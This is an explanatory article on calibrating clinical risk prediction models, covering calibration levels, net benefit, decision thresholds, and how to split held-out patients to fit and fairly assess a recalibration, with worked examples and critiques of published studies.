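# Calibrating clinical risk models on held-out patients and checking the calibration curve before use

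## What calibration is and why clinical decisions depend on it

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of an event, such as death within 30 days of an operation. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event occurs. For example, about 20% of patients given a risk of 20% should have the event. Doctors use these risks to decide whom to treat, test or send home, and patients use them to decide which tests and treatments to accept. A risk that is far too high or too low can therefore change a patient's care, even if the model ranks all patients correctly from lowest to highest risk.

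Risk models often lose calibration when they are used in a new hospital or when the patients change over the years. Analysts usually respond by recalibrating the model, which means fitting a correction to observed outcomes and applying it to the predicted risks. They commonly take a set of patients whose data were not used to build the model, fit the correction on half of them, and evaluate the corrected risks on the other half.

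Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 prediction models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19. Very few published models reach routine use, partly because nobody has fairly tested how they perform in the patients they are meant for.

### Events, risks and held-out data

The event must be something that either happens to a patient or does not, and its definition usually includes a time limit ("readmission within 30 days"). It can also be a condition that is already present but unconfirmed, such as cancer in a tumour that surgeons have not yet removed. The event rate is the share of patients who have the event. To build a model, researchers use data from past patients with known outcomes to look for a formula that turns facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure,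 into a risk that fits those outcomes.

A formula can fit chance patterns in the patients used to build it, which statisticians call overfitting. Collins and colleagues showed how large the effect can be with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They built models from four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise, on samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, and scored each model on the same patients they had used to build it. The score measured how well the model ranked patients, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model built on all the data scored 0.815. In the small samples, scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were systematically too high.

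A fair test of calibration uses held-out data, from patients whose records were not used to build the model. These patients may come from the same hospital or from a different place or period, which is a harder test.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who had the event above those who did not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which many papers call the c statistic. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not.

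The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one patient a risk of 40% and another a risk of 10%, and a programming error then divides every risk by 20. The two patients now have predicted risks of 2% and 0.5%. Every pair of patients keeps the same order, so the AUROC does not change. But the first patient's doctor sees a risk of 2% instead of 40%, and may well send the patient home.

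Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point about ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation.

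Dividing every risk by 20 is an extreme case, but milder versions of the fault are common, as in this invented example. A hospital uses a model to estimate the risk of emergency readmission within 30 days of planned surgery. Of its 8,000 held-out patients, 464 were readmitted, an event rate of 5.8%. The model assigns each patient one of four risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Readmissions expected | Readmissions observed | Observed proportion |
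|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,200 | 64 | 64 | 2% |
| 5% | 2,400 | 120 | 96 | 4% |
| 15% | 1,600 | 240 | 144 | 9% |
| 40% | 800 | 320 | 160 | 20% |
| All | 8,000 | 744 | 464 | 5.8% |

The model ranks patients decently, with an AUROC of 0.73, and readmissions rise with each step up in predicted risk. The lowest predicted risk matches the observed readmission rate, but the highest is twice the observed rate.

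*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the 20% threshold doctors then used to identify high-risk patients, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing between the models by AUROC alone would therefore have nearly doubled the number of men selected.

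The same paper lists the usual causes of poor calibration. A model developed in a hospital or country where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk where it is less common. Patients and treatments change over time, and measurements differ between laboratories. An overfitted model also gives risks that are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

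### Four levels of calibration

Agreement between predicted and observed risk can be defined more or less strictly. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels, each of which includes the ones below it.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the event rate. The simplest check is the O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number expected from the model's predictions. In the invented hospital, this ratio is 464/744, or 0.62, so the model's predicted risks are too high on average.

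Weak calibration demands in addition that the risks be neither too extreme nor too bunched together. Checking this takes a transformation called the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A risk of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. A risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and a logit of about −2.2, and a risk of 90% has a logit of about +2.2. Statisticians like the logit scale because it has no upper or lower limit, so they can add to a logit or multiply it and the result always converts back to a risk between 0 and 100%. For example, adding 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a risk of 10% to about 18% and a risk of 50% to about 67%.

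Two numbers describe miscalibration on the logit scale. The calibration intercept is the shift in logit needed to correct the average predicted risk. It is ideally 0 and is negative when the predicted risks are too high. The calibration slope is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the logit of the predicted risk. It is ideally 1 and is below 1 when the predicted risks are too extreme. The invented model has a slope of about 0.7. In the 894 women, ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its predicted risks were too low on average but had about the right spread.

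Moderate calibration means that, among patients given the same predicted risk, the observed proportion with the event equals that risk. Analysts check this with a calibration curve, which plots observed proportion against predicted risk. The calibration intercept and slope can both look perfect even when the curve bends away from the diagonal. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated patients, using a model that included a skewed laboratory value without the logarithm its true effect required. The model was weakly calibrated in the data used to build it, as standard fitting methods guarantee, but its curve still showed a mismatch between predicted risks and observed proportions.

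A model is strongly calibrated if its predicted risk is correct for every combination of the patient characteristics it includes. Moderate calibration, the level below, can still leave individuals with wrong predictions. If 20% of the patients given a risk of 20% have the event, but the rate is 10% among the younger ones and 30% among the older ones, the model is moderately calibrated at that risk but wrong for nearly everyone who receives it.

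Strong calibration is the ideal, but it is unattainable in practice because it requires a completely correct model. The mathematical form the builders chose may not match the true relation between patient characteristics and outcome. The model would also have to represent every curved effect and every interaction between predictors correctly. Measurement error distorts the predictors, and the distortion varies from place to place. Even the right form is not enough when data are limited. In the same simulations, a model with exactly the right form, built on 100 patients, had a calibration slope of 0.80 when tested on 10,000 new patients.

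Most datasets are too small even to check for strong calibration. Four predictors with three values each give 81 possible combinations. In a sample of 100 simulated patients, many combinations had only one patient, so their observed event rate could only be 0 or 100%. The results matched the ideal almost perfectly only when the researchers used 10 million patients to build the model and another 10 million to test it. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues conclude that model builders should aim for moderate calibration. That is a sensible target, but the example of older and younger patients above is a reason to check important subgroups separately when they include enough patients.

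### How harms and benefits set a decision threshold

A risk leads to a decision through a decision threshold, the risk at or above which a doctor offers a treatment or test. In the invented hospital the offer is a home visit by a nurse. A visit to a patient who would otherwise be readmitted brings some benefit, B. A visit to a patient who was never going to be readmitted costs time and money and worries people, a harm H. For a patient with risk p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

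p / (1 − p) = H / B

and the p that solves this equation is the threshold. Above it the visit is worth offering on average, and below it the visit is not.

The equation also works in reverse, so any threshold implies a view about harms and benefits. A threshold of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so whoever adopts it holds that the benefit of treating one patient with the event is nine times the harm of treating one without it. They accept up to nine false positives (patients at or above the threshold who do not have the event) for each true positive (those who do). At 20%, the ratio is four to one. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, illustrate this with a doctor who would not do more than five biopsies to find one cancer.

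Thresholds therefore come from medicine and from patients' preferences, and they reasonably differ. For ADNEX, guidance often recommends 10% as the risk of malignancy that justifies the more extensive operation. In discussions with researchers, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40%, which means accepting three for every two. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues warn against the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises a statistical score in the data, such as sensitivity plus specificity (the proportions of patients with and without the event that the model classifies correctly). This treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, which almost no one believes.

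This arithmetic assumes that a predicted risk of 10% matches a true risk of 10%. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 5%, a doctor who thinks they are accepting odds of nine to one is actually accepting nineteen to one.

### Net benefit, treating everyone and treating no one

Net benefit is the measure that carries this trade into the evaluation of a model. For a threshold t and n patients,

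net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. It is the proportion of true positives, less a charge for the false positives at the exchange rate that the threshold implies. The unit is true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.01 is worth as much as finding one patient with the event in every hundred, with no false positives at all.

A model needs a higher net benefit than two policies that don't use a model. "Treat none" has a net benefit of 0 because it produces no true or false positives. "Treat all" makes every patient with the event a true positive and every other patient a false positive. Its net benefit is positive when the threshold is below the event rate and negative when the threshold is above it, so treating everyone is better than treating no one only at thresholds below the event rate. If the model's net benefit is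 lower than that of either policy, patients would be better off under that policy.

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX classified 578 of the 894 women as high risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Its net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443. Operating extensively on all 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignancy, gives (434 − 460/9)/894, or 0.428. The model does better, but by less than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest, because nearly half the women had cancer and that makes operating on all of them a hard policy to beat.

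*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model has a higher net benefit than treating no one exactly when the observed event rate among patients at or above the risk threshold t is higher than t. It has a higher net benefit than treating everyone exactly when the observed event rate among patients below the threshold is lower than t. The first result holds because net benefit is positive when the ratio of true to false positives, TP/FP, exceeds t/(1 − t), which is equivalent to TP/(TP + FP) exceeding t. Similar algebra for the untreated patients gives the second result.

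If a model is moderately calibrated, each predicted risk matches the event rate among patients given that prediction. Patients at or above a 10% threshold then have an event rate of at least 10%, and patients below it have a rate under 10%. Using the model to decide whom to treat therefore cannot do worse than treating everyone or treating no one, apart from chance variation in the sample. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove this and add that weak calibration gives no such guarantee.

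At a threshold of 10%, the invented hospital gets these results:

| Policy | Visits | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit everyone | 8,000 | 464 | 7,536 | −0.047 |
| Use the model's risks | 2,400 | 304 | 2,096 | 0.0089 |
| Use correct risks | 800 | 160 | 640 | 0.0111 |

The miscalibrated model beats both policies, but it still wastes visits on 1,600 patients whose predicted risk is 15% and whose true risk is 9%, just below the 10% threshold. With correct risks, the hospital would make a third as many visits and get a higher net benefit. It would also reach 144 fewer patients who were going to be readmitted, and anyone who finds that unacceptable has a threshold below 10%. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue that this kind of miscalibration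 should also be called "clinically harmful", and that calibration is worth checking even when a model outperforms both policies.

### When a miscalibrated model is worse than none

Van Calster and Vickers simulated patients to find when miscalibration makes a model worse than one of the two policies. Each patient had a single predictor, whose average was higher among those with the event. They varied the distance between the two averages to produce AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They used event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, and 500,000 patients per setting, so that chance had almost no effect on the results. Because the data were simulated, they knew every patient's true risk. They then miscalibrated the risks, without changing the AUROC, by setting the calibration intercept to values between −2 and 2 or the slope to values between 0.25 and 2.

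Miscalibration always lowered net benefit. Whether it made the model worse than a simple policy depended on the direction of the error and on the threshold:

| Fault in the risks | Where the model could do harm |
|---|---|
| Too high overall | Thresholds above the event rate (worse than treating no one) |
| Too low overall | Thresholds below the event rate (worse than treating everyone) |
| Too extreme (slope below 1) | Both of these |
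| Too close to the event rate (slope above 1) | Nowhere |

Hoessly's conditions explain the pattern. When predicted risks are too high, some patients are treated whose actual risk is below the threshold, and they can pull the treated group's event rate below it too. In the invented hospital, this happens if the managers decide that visits are expensive and raise the threshold to 25%. Nurses then visit the 800 patients with a predicted risk of 40%. Of these, 160 (20%) are readmitted and 640 are not, so the net benefit is (160 − 640/3)/8,000, or about −0.007. The hospital would do better without the model. Correct risks would have led to no visits at that threshold.

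A model that pulls all its risks towards the event rate is also harmless in this sense. A patient it still places above a high threshold has a true risk that is even higher, so the patients it selects are worth treating, though it misses others whose true risk is also above the threshold.

The damage was smaller when discrimination was high and when the threshold lay close to the event rate. The simulation is simpler than practice, with one predictor and smooth distortions. Van Calster and Vickers acknowledge that real miscalibration takes other forms, but they think it reasonable to expect the same conclusions. I see little reason to doubt this, since Hoessly's conditions hold for any set of predictions.

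Van Calster and Vickers also give a case from practice. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation brings no benefit if the tissue is benign. Van Calster and Vickers built a model to predict benign tissue from 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had it, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, 27% of whom did. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, which might seem a modest loss, but the calibration slope was 0.53. At thresholds up to 15%, the model was worse than assuming that every patient had benign tissue, and at thresholds between 65% and 90%, it was worse than assuming that none did. After they corrected the risks with the calibration curve from Indiana, the model's net benefit no longer fell below that of either assumption. However, they used the same 315 patients to make and test the correction,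 so the result probably overstates its benefit.

Published examples fit the pattern as well. The NICE Framingham model overestimated risk and was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher, which were above the event rates of 6.6% in women and 8.7% in men. Among men referred for prostate biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer, one model underestimated risk and was harmful at thresholds below that rate, while another overestimated risk and was harmful at thresholds above it.

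### Calibration and cost in a study of readmissions

Hospitals pay for readmissions, so the same problem can be expressed in money. In *Beyond discrimination*, Walsh and colleagues (2017) used the electronic records of 120,000 admissions to an academic hospital in Manhattan to build separate models of 30-day readmission from any cause, for congestive heart failure, and for coronary artery disease. The AUROC was 0.7 for readmission from any cause and 0.86 (uncertainty range 0.78 to 0.93) for heart failure.

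The researchers then compared ways to correct the models' predicted risks. Prevalence adjustment corrects for a difference in event rate. Logistic calibration and Platt scaling, two closely related methods, fit a correction to the observed outcomes. These two performed best, but the researchers had to look at several calibration measures together to see this, especially the slope and intercept.

Finally, they replaced harms and benefits with costs. The best threshold for starting an intervention varied with the reason for readmission, the event rate and the recalibration method. The method matters most to a hospital because two analysts with the same model and the same patients could recommend different thresholds just because they recalibrated differently. For readmission from any cause, with a published cost of $11,862 per readmission, they estimated that a hospital should spend at most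 $1,720 per patient on an intervention, or about 14.5% of the cost of a readmission.

The dollar figures need some care because the study used old records from one hospital and calculated the savings from assumed costs, rather than measuring them in a real programme. The finding that poor calibration can raise the cost of an intervention is better supported. It follows from the same arithmetic as net benefit, since overestimating risk leads to spending on interventions for patients who do not need them.

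### Good calibration is not enough

A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Suppose the invented hospital replaces its model with a rule that gives each of the 8,000 patients a risk of 5.8%. The rule predicts 464 readmissions and 464 occur, so its mean calibration is perfect. It also meets the definition of moderate calibration, since 5.8% of the patients given that risk are readmitted. But it cannot distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. The hospital would send nurses to no one at a threshold of 10% and to everyone at 5%. The rule's net benefit always equals that of the better of these two policies, which the hospital could follow without a model.

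Discrimination makes a calibrated model more useful, and how much of it a hospital needs depends on the decision. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues say that there is no AUROC above which a model can be called "useful". From 32 performance measures, they recommend that every evaluation report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, keeps the same list.

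## Dividing held-out patients into a calibration half and an assessment half

The analysts at the invented hospital want to correct their model's risks, and they want to know how well the corrected risks will match outcomes in future patients. Both tasks need patients with known outcomes, and the same patients cannot serve for both. The usual procedure goes in this order:

1. Freeze the model.
2. Compare its uncorrected risks with outcomes in all the held-out patients.
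3. Stop there if the risks are good enough. Split the patients only to fit a correction.
4. Assign whole patients to the two halves, and never single admissions.
5. Keep the event rate the same in both halves, or else split by date.
6. Fit the correction on the calibration half.
7. Judge the corrected risks on the assessment half, once.

### Before the split

Freezing the model means fixing everything that affects its predicted risks, including the rules for missing values and the diagnosis codes that define each predictor. An analyst who changes any of this after looking at the held-out patients has used them to build the model, so they are no longer held out. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction models, defines evaluation data as distinct from training data. By that definition, the calibration half is training data for the corrected model, and only the assessment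 half can be used to evaluate it.

The second step uses all 8,000 held-out patients, so the check includes 464 readmissions instead of 232. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a related guideline, repeats earlier advice that researchers should measure an existing model's performance in new data before they update it. Correcting risks that are already right only adds chance error and leaves half as many patients for the check.

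The invented model clearly needs a correction, since its O:E ratio is 0.62 and its slope is about 0.7. Less clear cases need a rule. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study, evaluates the rule of recalibrating only if a statistical test rejects the uncorrected risks at the 5% level. But the test depends on sample size, so it can miss serious miscalibration in 100 patients and reject a model over trivial miscalibration in 100,000.

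Checking the model's calibration on all 8,000 held-out patients before splitting them reveals information about the assessment half. This does little harm if the analyst uses the check only to decide whether to correct the model. But an analyst who also uses that calibration curve to choose the shape of the correction has partly fitted the correction to the assessment half. Choosing the method in advance, or from the calibration half alone, is safer.

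### Assigning patients

Hospital databases usually have one row per admission, so some patients have several rows. Admissions of the same person share illnesses, a home and much else that affects the outcome. If a patient has admissions in both halves, the assessment half no longer contains only new patients, and the corrected risks can look more accurate than they are.

The problem grows with the number of rows per patient. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Justifying model complexity*, cut recordings of 101 operations into 5-second windows to detect the body's response to painful stimuli under anaesthesia. About 18,500 minutes of surgery gives more than 200,000 rows, and a random split of the rows would put practically every patient in both halves. Lee and colleagues tested their models by leaving out one whole operation at a time, which avoids this problem.

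Chance can also divide the events unevenly. In 19 out of 20 random splits of the invented hospital's patients, each half would get between about 211 and 253 of the 464 readmissions. A correction fitted on a half with 253 would predict about 253 in the other half, where only 211 occurred, so the O:E ratio would be 0.83 by chance. With fewer patients, the fit can fail because the sample contains no events, which happens about one time in twenty in a random sample of 100 patients at an event rate of 3%.

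The remedy is to stratify the split by outcome. The analyst randomly divides the patients with the event equally between the two halves, then does the same with the patients without it. For the invented hospital, this gives two halves of 4,000 patients, each with 232 readmissions.

### Why a correction looks perfect in its own patients

Logistic recalibration replaces each predicted risk p with a corrected risk q:

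logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

The analyst chooses the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. Let y be 1 for a patient who has the event and 0 for one who does not. At the best a and b, two sums over the patients used in the fit are exactly zero:

Σ (y − q) = 0

Σ (y − q) × logit(p) = 0

The first equation makes the number of observed events, Σy, equal the number of expected events, Σq, so the O:E ratio in these patients is 1. The calibration intercept is 0 because the average prediction needs no further shift.

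To find the calibration slope, the analyst fits the same kind of regression again, this time on logit(q). An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, which leave every q unchanged, are the best fit if Σ(y − q) and Σ[(y − q) × logit(q)] are both zero. The first fit already made Σ(y − q) and Σ[(y − q) × logit(p)] zero. Since logit(q) = a + b × logit(p), Σ[(y − q) × logit(q)] equals a × Σ(y − q) + b × Σ[(y − q) × logit(p)], so it is also zero. The regression has only one best fit unless the corrected risks are all identical, so the slope must be 1.

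This argument holds however good or bad the model is. Even if the hospital replaced its risks with random numbers and recalibrated them, the O:E ratio, intercept and slope would still be perfect in the patients used to fit the recalibration.

Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, and the height of each step is the observed proportion of events among the patients on it. Predicted and observed risk therefore agree exactly on every step, so any measure of calibration error that groups patients by corrected risk without splitting a step is zero, apart from rounding.

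In this example, we split the invented hospital's held-out patients evenly and fit isotonic regression on the calibration half. For simplicity, each half has the same number of patients at each predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients in each half | Readmissions, calibration half | Corrected risk | Readmissions, assessment half | Observed proportion, assessment half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
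| 2% | 1,600 | 28 | 1.75% | 36 | 2.25% |
| 5% | 1,200 | 54 | 4.5% | 42 | 3.5% |
| 15% | 800 | 68 | 8.5% | 76 | 9.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 82 | 20.5% | 78 | 19.5% |
| All | 4,000 | 232 | 5.8% | 232 | 5.8% |

In the assessment half, the correction reduces the average gap between predicted risk and observed proportion from 3.7 to 0.8 percentage points. The gap is zero in the calibration half, but the correction was fitted to those patients, so 0.8 is the fair figure to report.

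The last row shows a side effect of stratifying. The corrected risks predict 232 readmissions in the assessment half, and exactly 232 occur, because the split gave both halves the same number of readmissions. After a stratified split, the O:E ratio in the assessment half is close to 1 almost by construction. The assessment half can still test the slope and the curve, but testing the average risk requires patients whose event rate the analyst did not fix, such as those from a later period.

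### Three published examples of the mistake

eFalls is a model for people aged 65 and over that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital visit for a fall or fracture within 12 months. Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, tested it on 32,410 patients aged 18 to 65 at an English mental health and learning disability trust. About 670 of them had such a fall. The uncorrected risks were too low, with an O:E ratio of 1.60 and a slope of 1.22. The researchers fitted a logistic recalibration on the whole cohort, judged it on the same people, and reported a slope of 1.000 and an O:E ratio of 1.000. The two equations allow no other values.

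Their confidence intervals don't help, because they come from resampling the same patients. The interval for the O:E ratio, 0.98 to 1.02, is also far too narrow, because the researchers kept the number of falls fixed in every resample. Chance alone would make a count of 670 falls vary by about 8% either way.

The subgroup results have a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues state that they fitted one correction and applied it to everyone, which divides every subgroup's slope by the same number, here 1.223. The slope for men should therefore fall from 1.304 to 1.07. For the 1,467 people with a learning disability and no mental health condition, it should fall from 0.763 to 0.62, which means that their corrected risks are much too extreme. They report a corrected slope of 1.000 for every subgroup. Either they fitted a separate correction in each one, contrary to their stated method, or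 the figures are wrong.

The overall correction may still be sound. It has only two coefficients, and 670 events are plenty to estimate them, so it would probably do well in similar patients from the same trust. But the paper reports no test that could have shown the correction to be unsound.

Lee and colleagues compared two corrections for one of their models of the response to painful stimuli. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed risk over groups of rows. The ECE was 0.151 for the uncorrected model, 0.051 after Platt scaling and 0.00000000714 after isotonic regression. No correction is that accurate on new patients. An ECE that small is the rounding error left when isotonic regression is evaluated on the same data used to fit it, and they describe no separate data for fitting in the methods section.

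The change in AUROC supports the same conclusion. The AUROC should hardly have changed, but it rose from 0.649 to 0.663 after isotonic regression. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* that a correction that never reverses the order of two risks can change the AUROC only by creating ties. Isotonic regression creates ties by merging neighbouring groups wherever the lower-risk group had the higher event rate. In the data used for the fit, every merger therefore replaces a wrong ordering with a tie, so the AUROC can only rise.

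Lee and colleagues may also have tested the two methods unequally. They could not fit Platt scaling for operations whose opening minutes lacked either events or non-events, which suggests that they fitted it on those minutes and tested it on the rest of the operation. If so, they found isotonic regression significantly better after testing it on the data used to fit it and testing Platt scaling on new data.

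In the third example, *Predicting 5-Year Mortality After Prosthetic Joint Infection*, Joachim, Gettleman and colleagues (2026) chose between three corrections. They built a model on 80% of their patients and kept 2,512 for validation. They fitted isotonic regression, Platt scaling and beta calibration (a more flexible relative of Platt scaling) on those 2,512. The three had almost the same Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (0.102, 0.103 and 0.103). They chose beta calibration because its curve was smoother, and then reported its errors in the same 2,512 patients.

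Across ten groups of about 250 patients, the average gap between predicted and observed mortality fell from 1.9 to 1.4 percentage points. This probably overstates the improvement. Calibration barely improved in the highest-risk group, where the corrected model predicted that 36% would die and 41% did. The three methods performed so similarly that choosing among them did little harm. A sound design would have fitted and compared all three on one part of the validation set and assessed the chosen method on the rest.

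The same reasoning supports judging the correction on the assessment half only once. An analyst who dislikes the result, changes the correction and tries again is fitting the correction to that half. Collins and colleagues warn that random splitting invites researchers to take several looks until the results satisfy them. Fixing the split, the correction and the measures in advance removes most of the temptation.

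### Corrections judged on unused patients

Ruberu, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Bayesian Learning Model*, tested a model that predicts which young cannabis users will develop cannabis use disorder. The disorder developed in 53 of 424 people from Michigan and 105 of 637 from Christchurch, New Zealand. The model predicted about half as many cases as occurred in Michigan and less than a third as many as occurred in Christchurch. The researchers corrected only the intercept, first using each whole cohort. The ratio of expected to observed cases, the inverse of the O:E ratio, became 0.999 and 0.995. It had to be close to 1 because they fitted the intercept to the same people they used to calculate the ratio.

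They then checked the correction by splitting each cohort in half, with equal numbers of cases, fitting the intercept on one half and applying it to the other. Because the halves were small, they repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. Averaging is legitimate, but picking the best of the 20 splits would not be. The mean ratio in the halves not used for fitting was 0.99 in both cohorts.

This is much better practice than in the three studies above, but the result is weaker evidence than it appears. The halves had equal numbers of cases, so the ratio was bound to be near 1. The researchers report only averages, which can hide wide variation between splits when each Michigan half has 26 or 27 cases. They also report no slope or curve for the halves not used for the correction. Correcting the intercept fixes the total number of predicted cases but does little to correct errors within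 groups. Even in the full Christchurch cohort, the corrected model predicted 9 cases in the fifth of people at lowest risk, where 3 occurred. It predicted 58 cases among men, where there were 74, and 47 among women, where there were 31.

Chakraborty and Bashar (2026), in *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma*, used three separate sets of children from a national survey. They built five models on 4,914 children, fitted the corrections on another 1,638 and tested the models on a further 2,808. After isotonic regression, the ECE on the last set was between 0.009 and 0.018, at least a million times larger than in the nociception study. The AUROC fell slightly in all five models, as expected when the ties from isotonic regression appear in new data.

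Platt scaling made the ECE worse in four of the five models, and isotonic regression made it worse in two. Most of the models were fairly well calibrated before correction, and the one with the lowest uncorrected ECE, 0.011, got worse under both methods. Checking that model's uncorrected risks first would have given a good reason to leave it uncorrected. The paper's methods section describes a 60/40 split instead of three sets, and the three sets add up to 9,360 children although the survey had 9,813.

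### Splitting at random, by date or by hospital

Two random halves of the same records contain the same mix of patients, treated by the same staff in the same years. A good result on the assessment half therefore means that the correction works for patients like those used to fit it. Collins and colleagues object to calling such halves "independent" because both come from one source. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to correcting an AI model's confidence scores, also distinguishes random portions from a whole separate set of items, and recommends holding out both.

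A hospital that will use the model next year needs to know whether a correction fitted on past patients works for later ones. Splitting the patients by date tests this. The analyst fits the correction on the earlier patients and assesses it on the later ones, without equalising the event rates, because the test should also reveal any change in the event rate. Both halves must include only patients with complete follow-up, which for the invented hospital means 30 days after surgery.

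*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes Davis and colleagues' study of a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. Over the six years after its development, the original model came to overestimate risk. A version that the researchers monitored, retrained once and recalibrated twice was better calibrated. Randomly splitting the patients from all six years would have put early and late patients in both halves and hidden the trend.

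When patients are split by date, the correction comes from the earliest patients, who are the least like future patients, and a single cut gives only one comparison between periods. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, and report that some methodologists consider testing on a later period a weak form of external validation, because only the calendar time differs. A split by date is still closer to actual use than a random split, and is the better choice when both periods have enough events.

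When several hospitals share a model, the analyst can split the patients by hospital. The protocol for *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss* describes a plan to update a model on two hospitals and test it on a third, repeating this until each hospital has been the test hospital. This shows whether a correction works at a hospital whose data were not used to make it.

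### Equal and unequal shares

An even split is a sensible default, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the analyst puts a share f of the patients in the calibration half and splits at random without stratifying. The O:E ratio in the other part then varies by chance for two reasons: the correction depends on the events in the first part, and the check depends on the events in the second. The variance from each source is roughly proportional to one over its number of events, so the total is proportional to

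1/f + 1/(1 − f)

The uncertainty is proportional to the square root of 1/f + 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of patients in one part. This sum is smallest, at 4, when f is one half. With a third of the patients in one part, the sum is 4.5 and the uncertainty is only 6% wider. With an 80/20 split, the sum is 6.25 and the uncertainty is 25% wider. Any share between a third and two thirds is about as good as an even split, and the number of events matters far more than the exact share.

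The best split can depend on the correction method. Logistic recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it can be fitted on the smaller part, which leaves more patients for the calibration curve. Isotonic regression may estimate dozens of steps and needs more patients. Chakraborty and Bashar fitted their corrections on 37% of the held-out children.

When data are very scarce, halving them hurts calibration. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) tested a flexible two-stage correction with 200 labelled examples, in machine learning rather than medicine. The expected calibration error was 0.332 when both stages used the same examples, 0.096 with an even split, and 0.076 with cross-fitting, which rotates the examples so that each serves in both stages.

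### Refitting the correction before release

After the assessment, the analysts can release the correction fitted on half of their patients, or refit it on all 8,000 and release that version. Refitting doubles the number of events, which cuts the chance error in the correction by about 30%. If the patients were split by date, refitting also brings in the most recent ones. But the analysts then have no unused patients on which to assess the new version.

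Programmers face the same choice. In *Clarification on data usage when fitting a workflow with a tailor post-processor*, a thread on the software company Posit's forum, a user wants to refit a model on all the data before putting it into service, as many courses teach. The reply is that after refitting you can no longer say how well the model works.

Strictly, a correction refitted on all the held-out patients has not itself been assessed. The usual defence of refitting is that the assessment tested the procedure, which should do at least as well with more data. Collins and colleagues recommend something similar for building models: use all the data for the final model, and estimate its performance from temporary models built on parts of the data. But this defence relies on an expectation, and a mathematical guarantee for one version does not automatically apply to another. *Noisy-Label Calibration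 with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a bound on calibration error for corrections fitted on rotating parts of the data, but states that it does not establish the calibration of a single correction made by combining them.

*Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients* tested models of harm from the antibiotic tigecycline on later patients, 380 for liver injury and 114 for clotting problems. The researchers then rebuilt each model on the combined training and validation data, found no significant difference from the original (p = 0.243 and p = 0.757), and adopted the rebuilt versions for clinical use. These results are weak support for using the rebuilt models, because a test in groups this small can easily miss a difference that matters.

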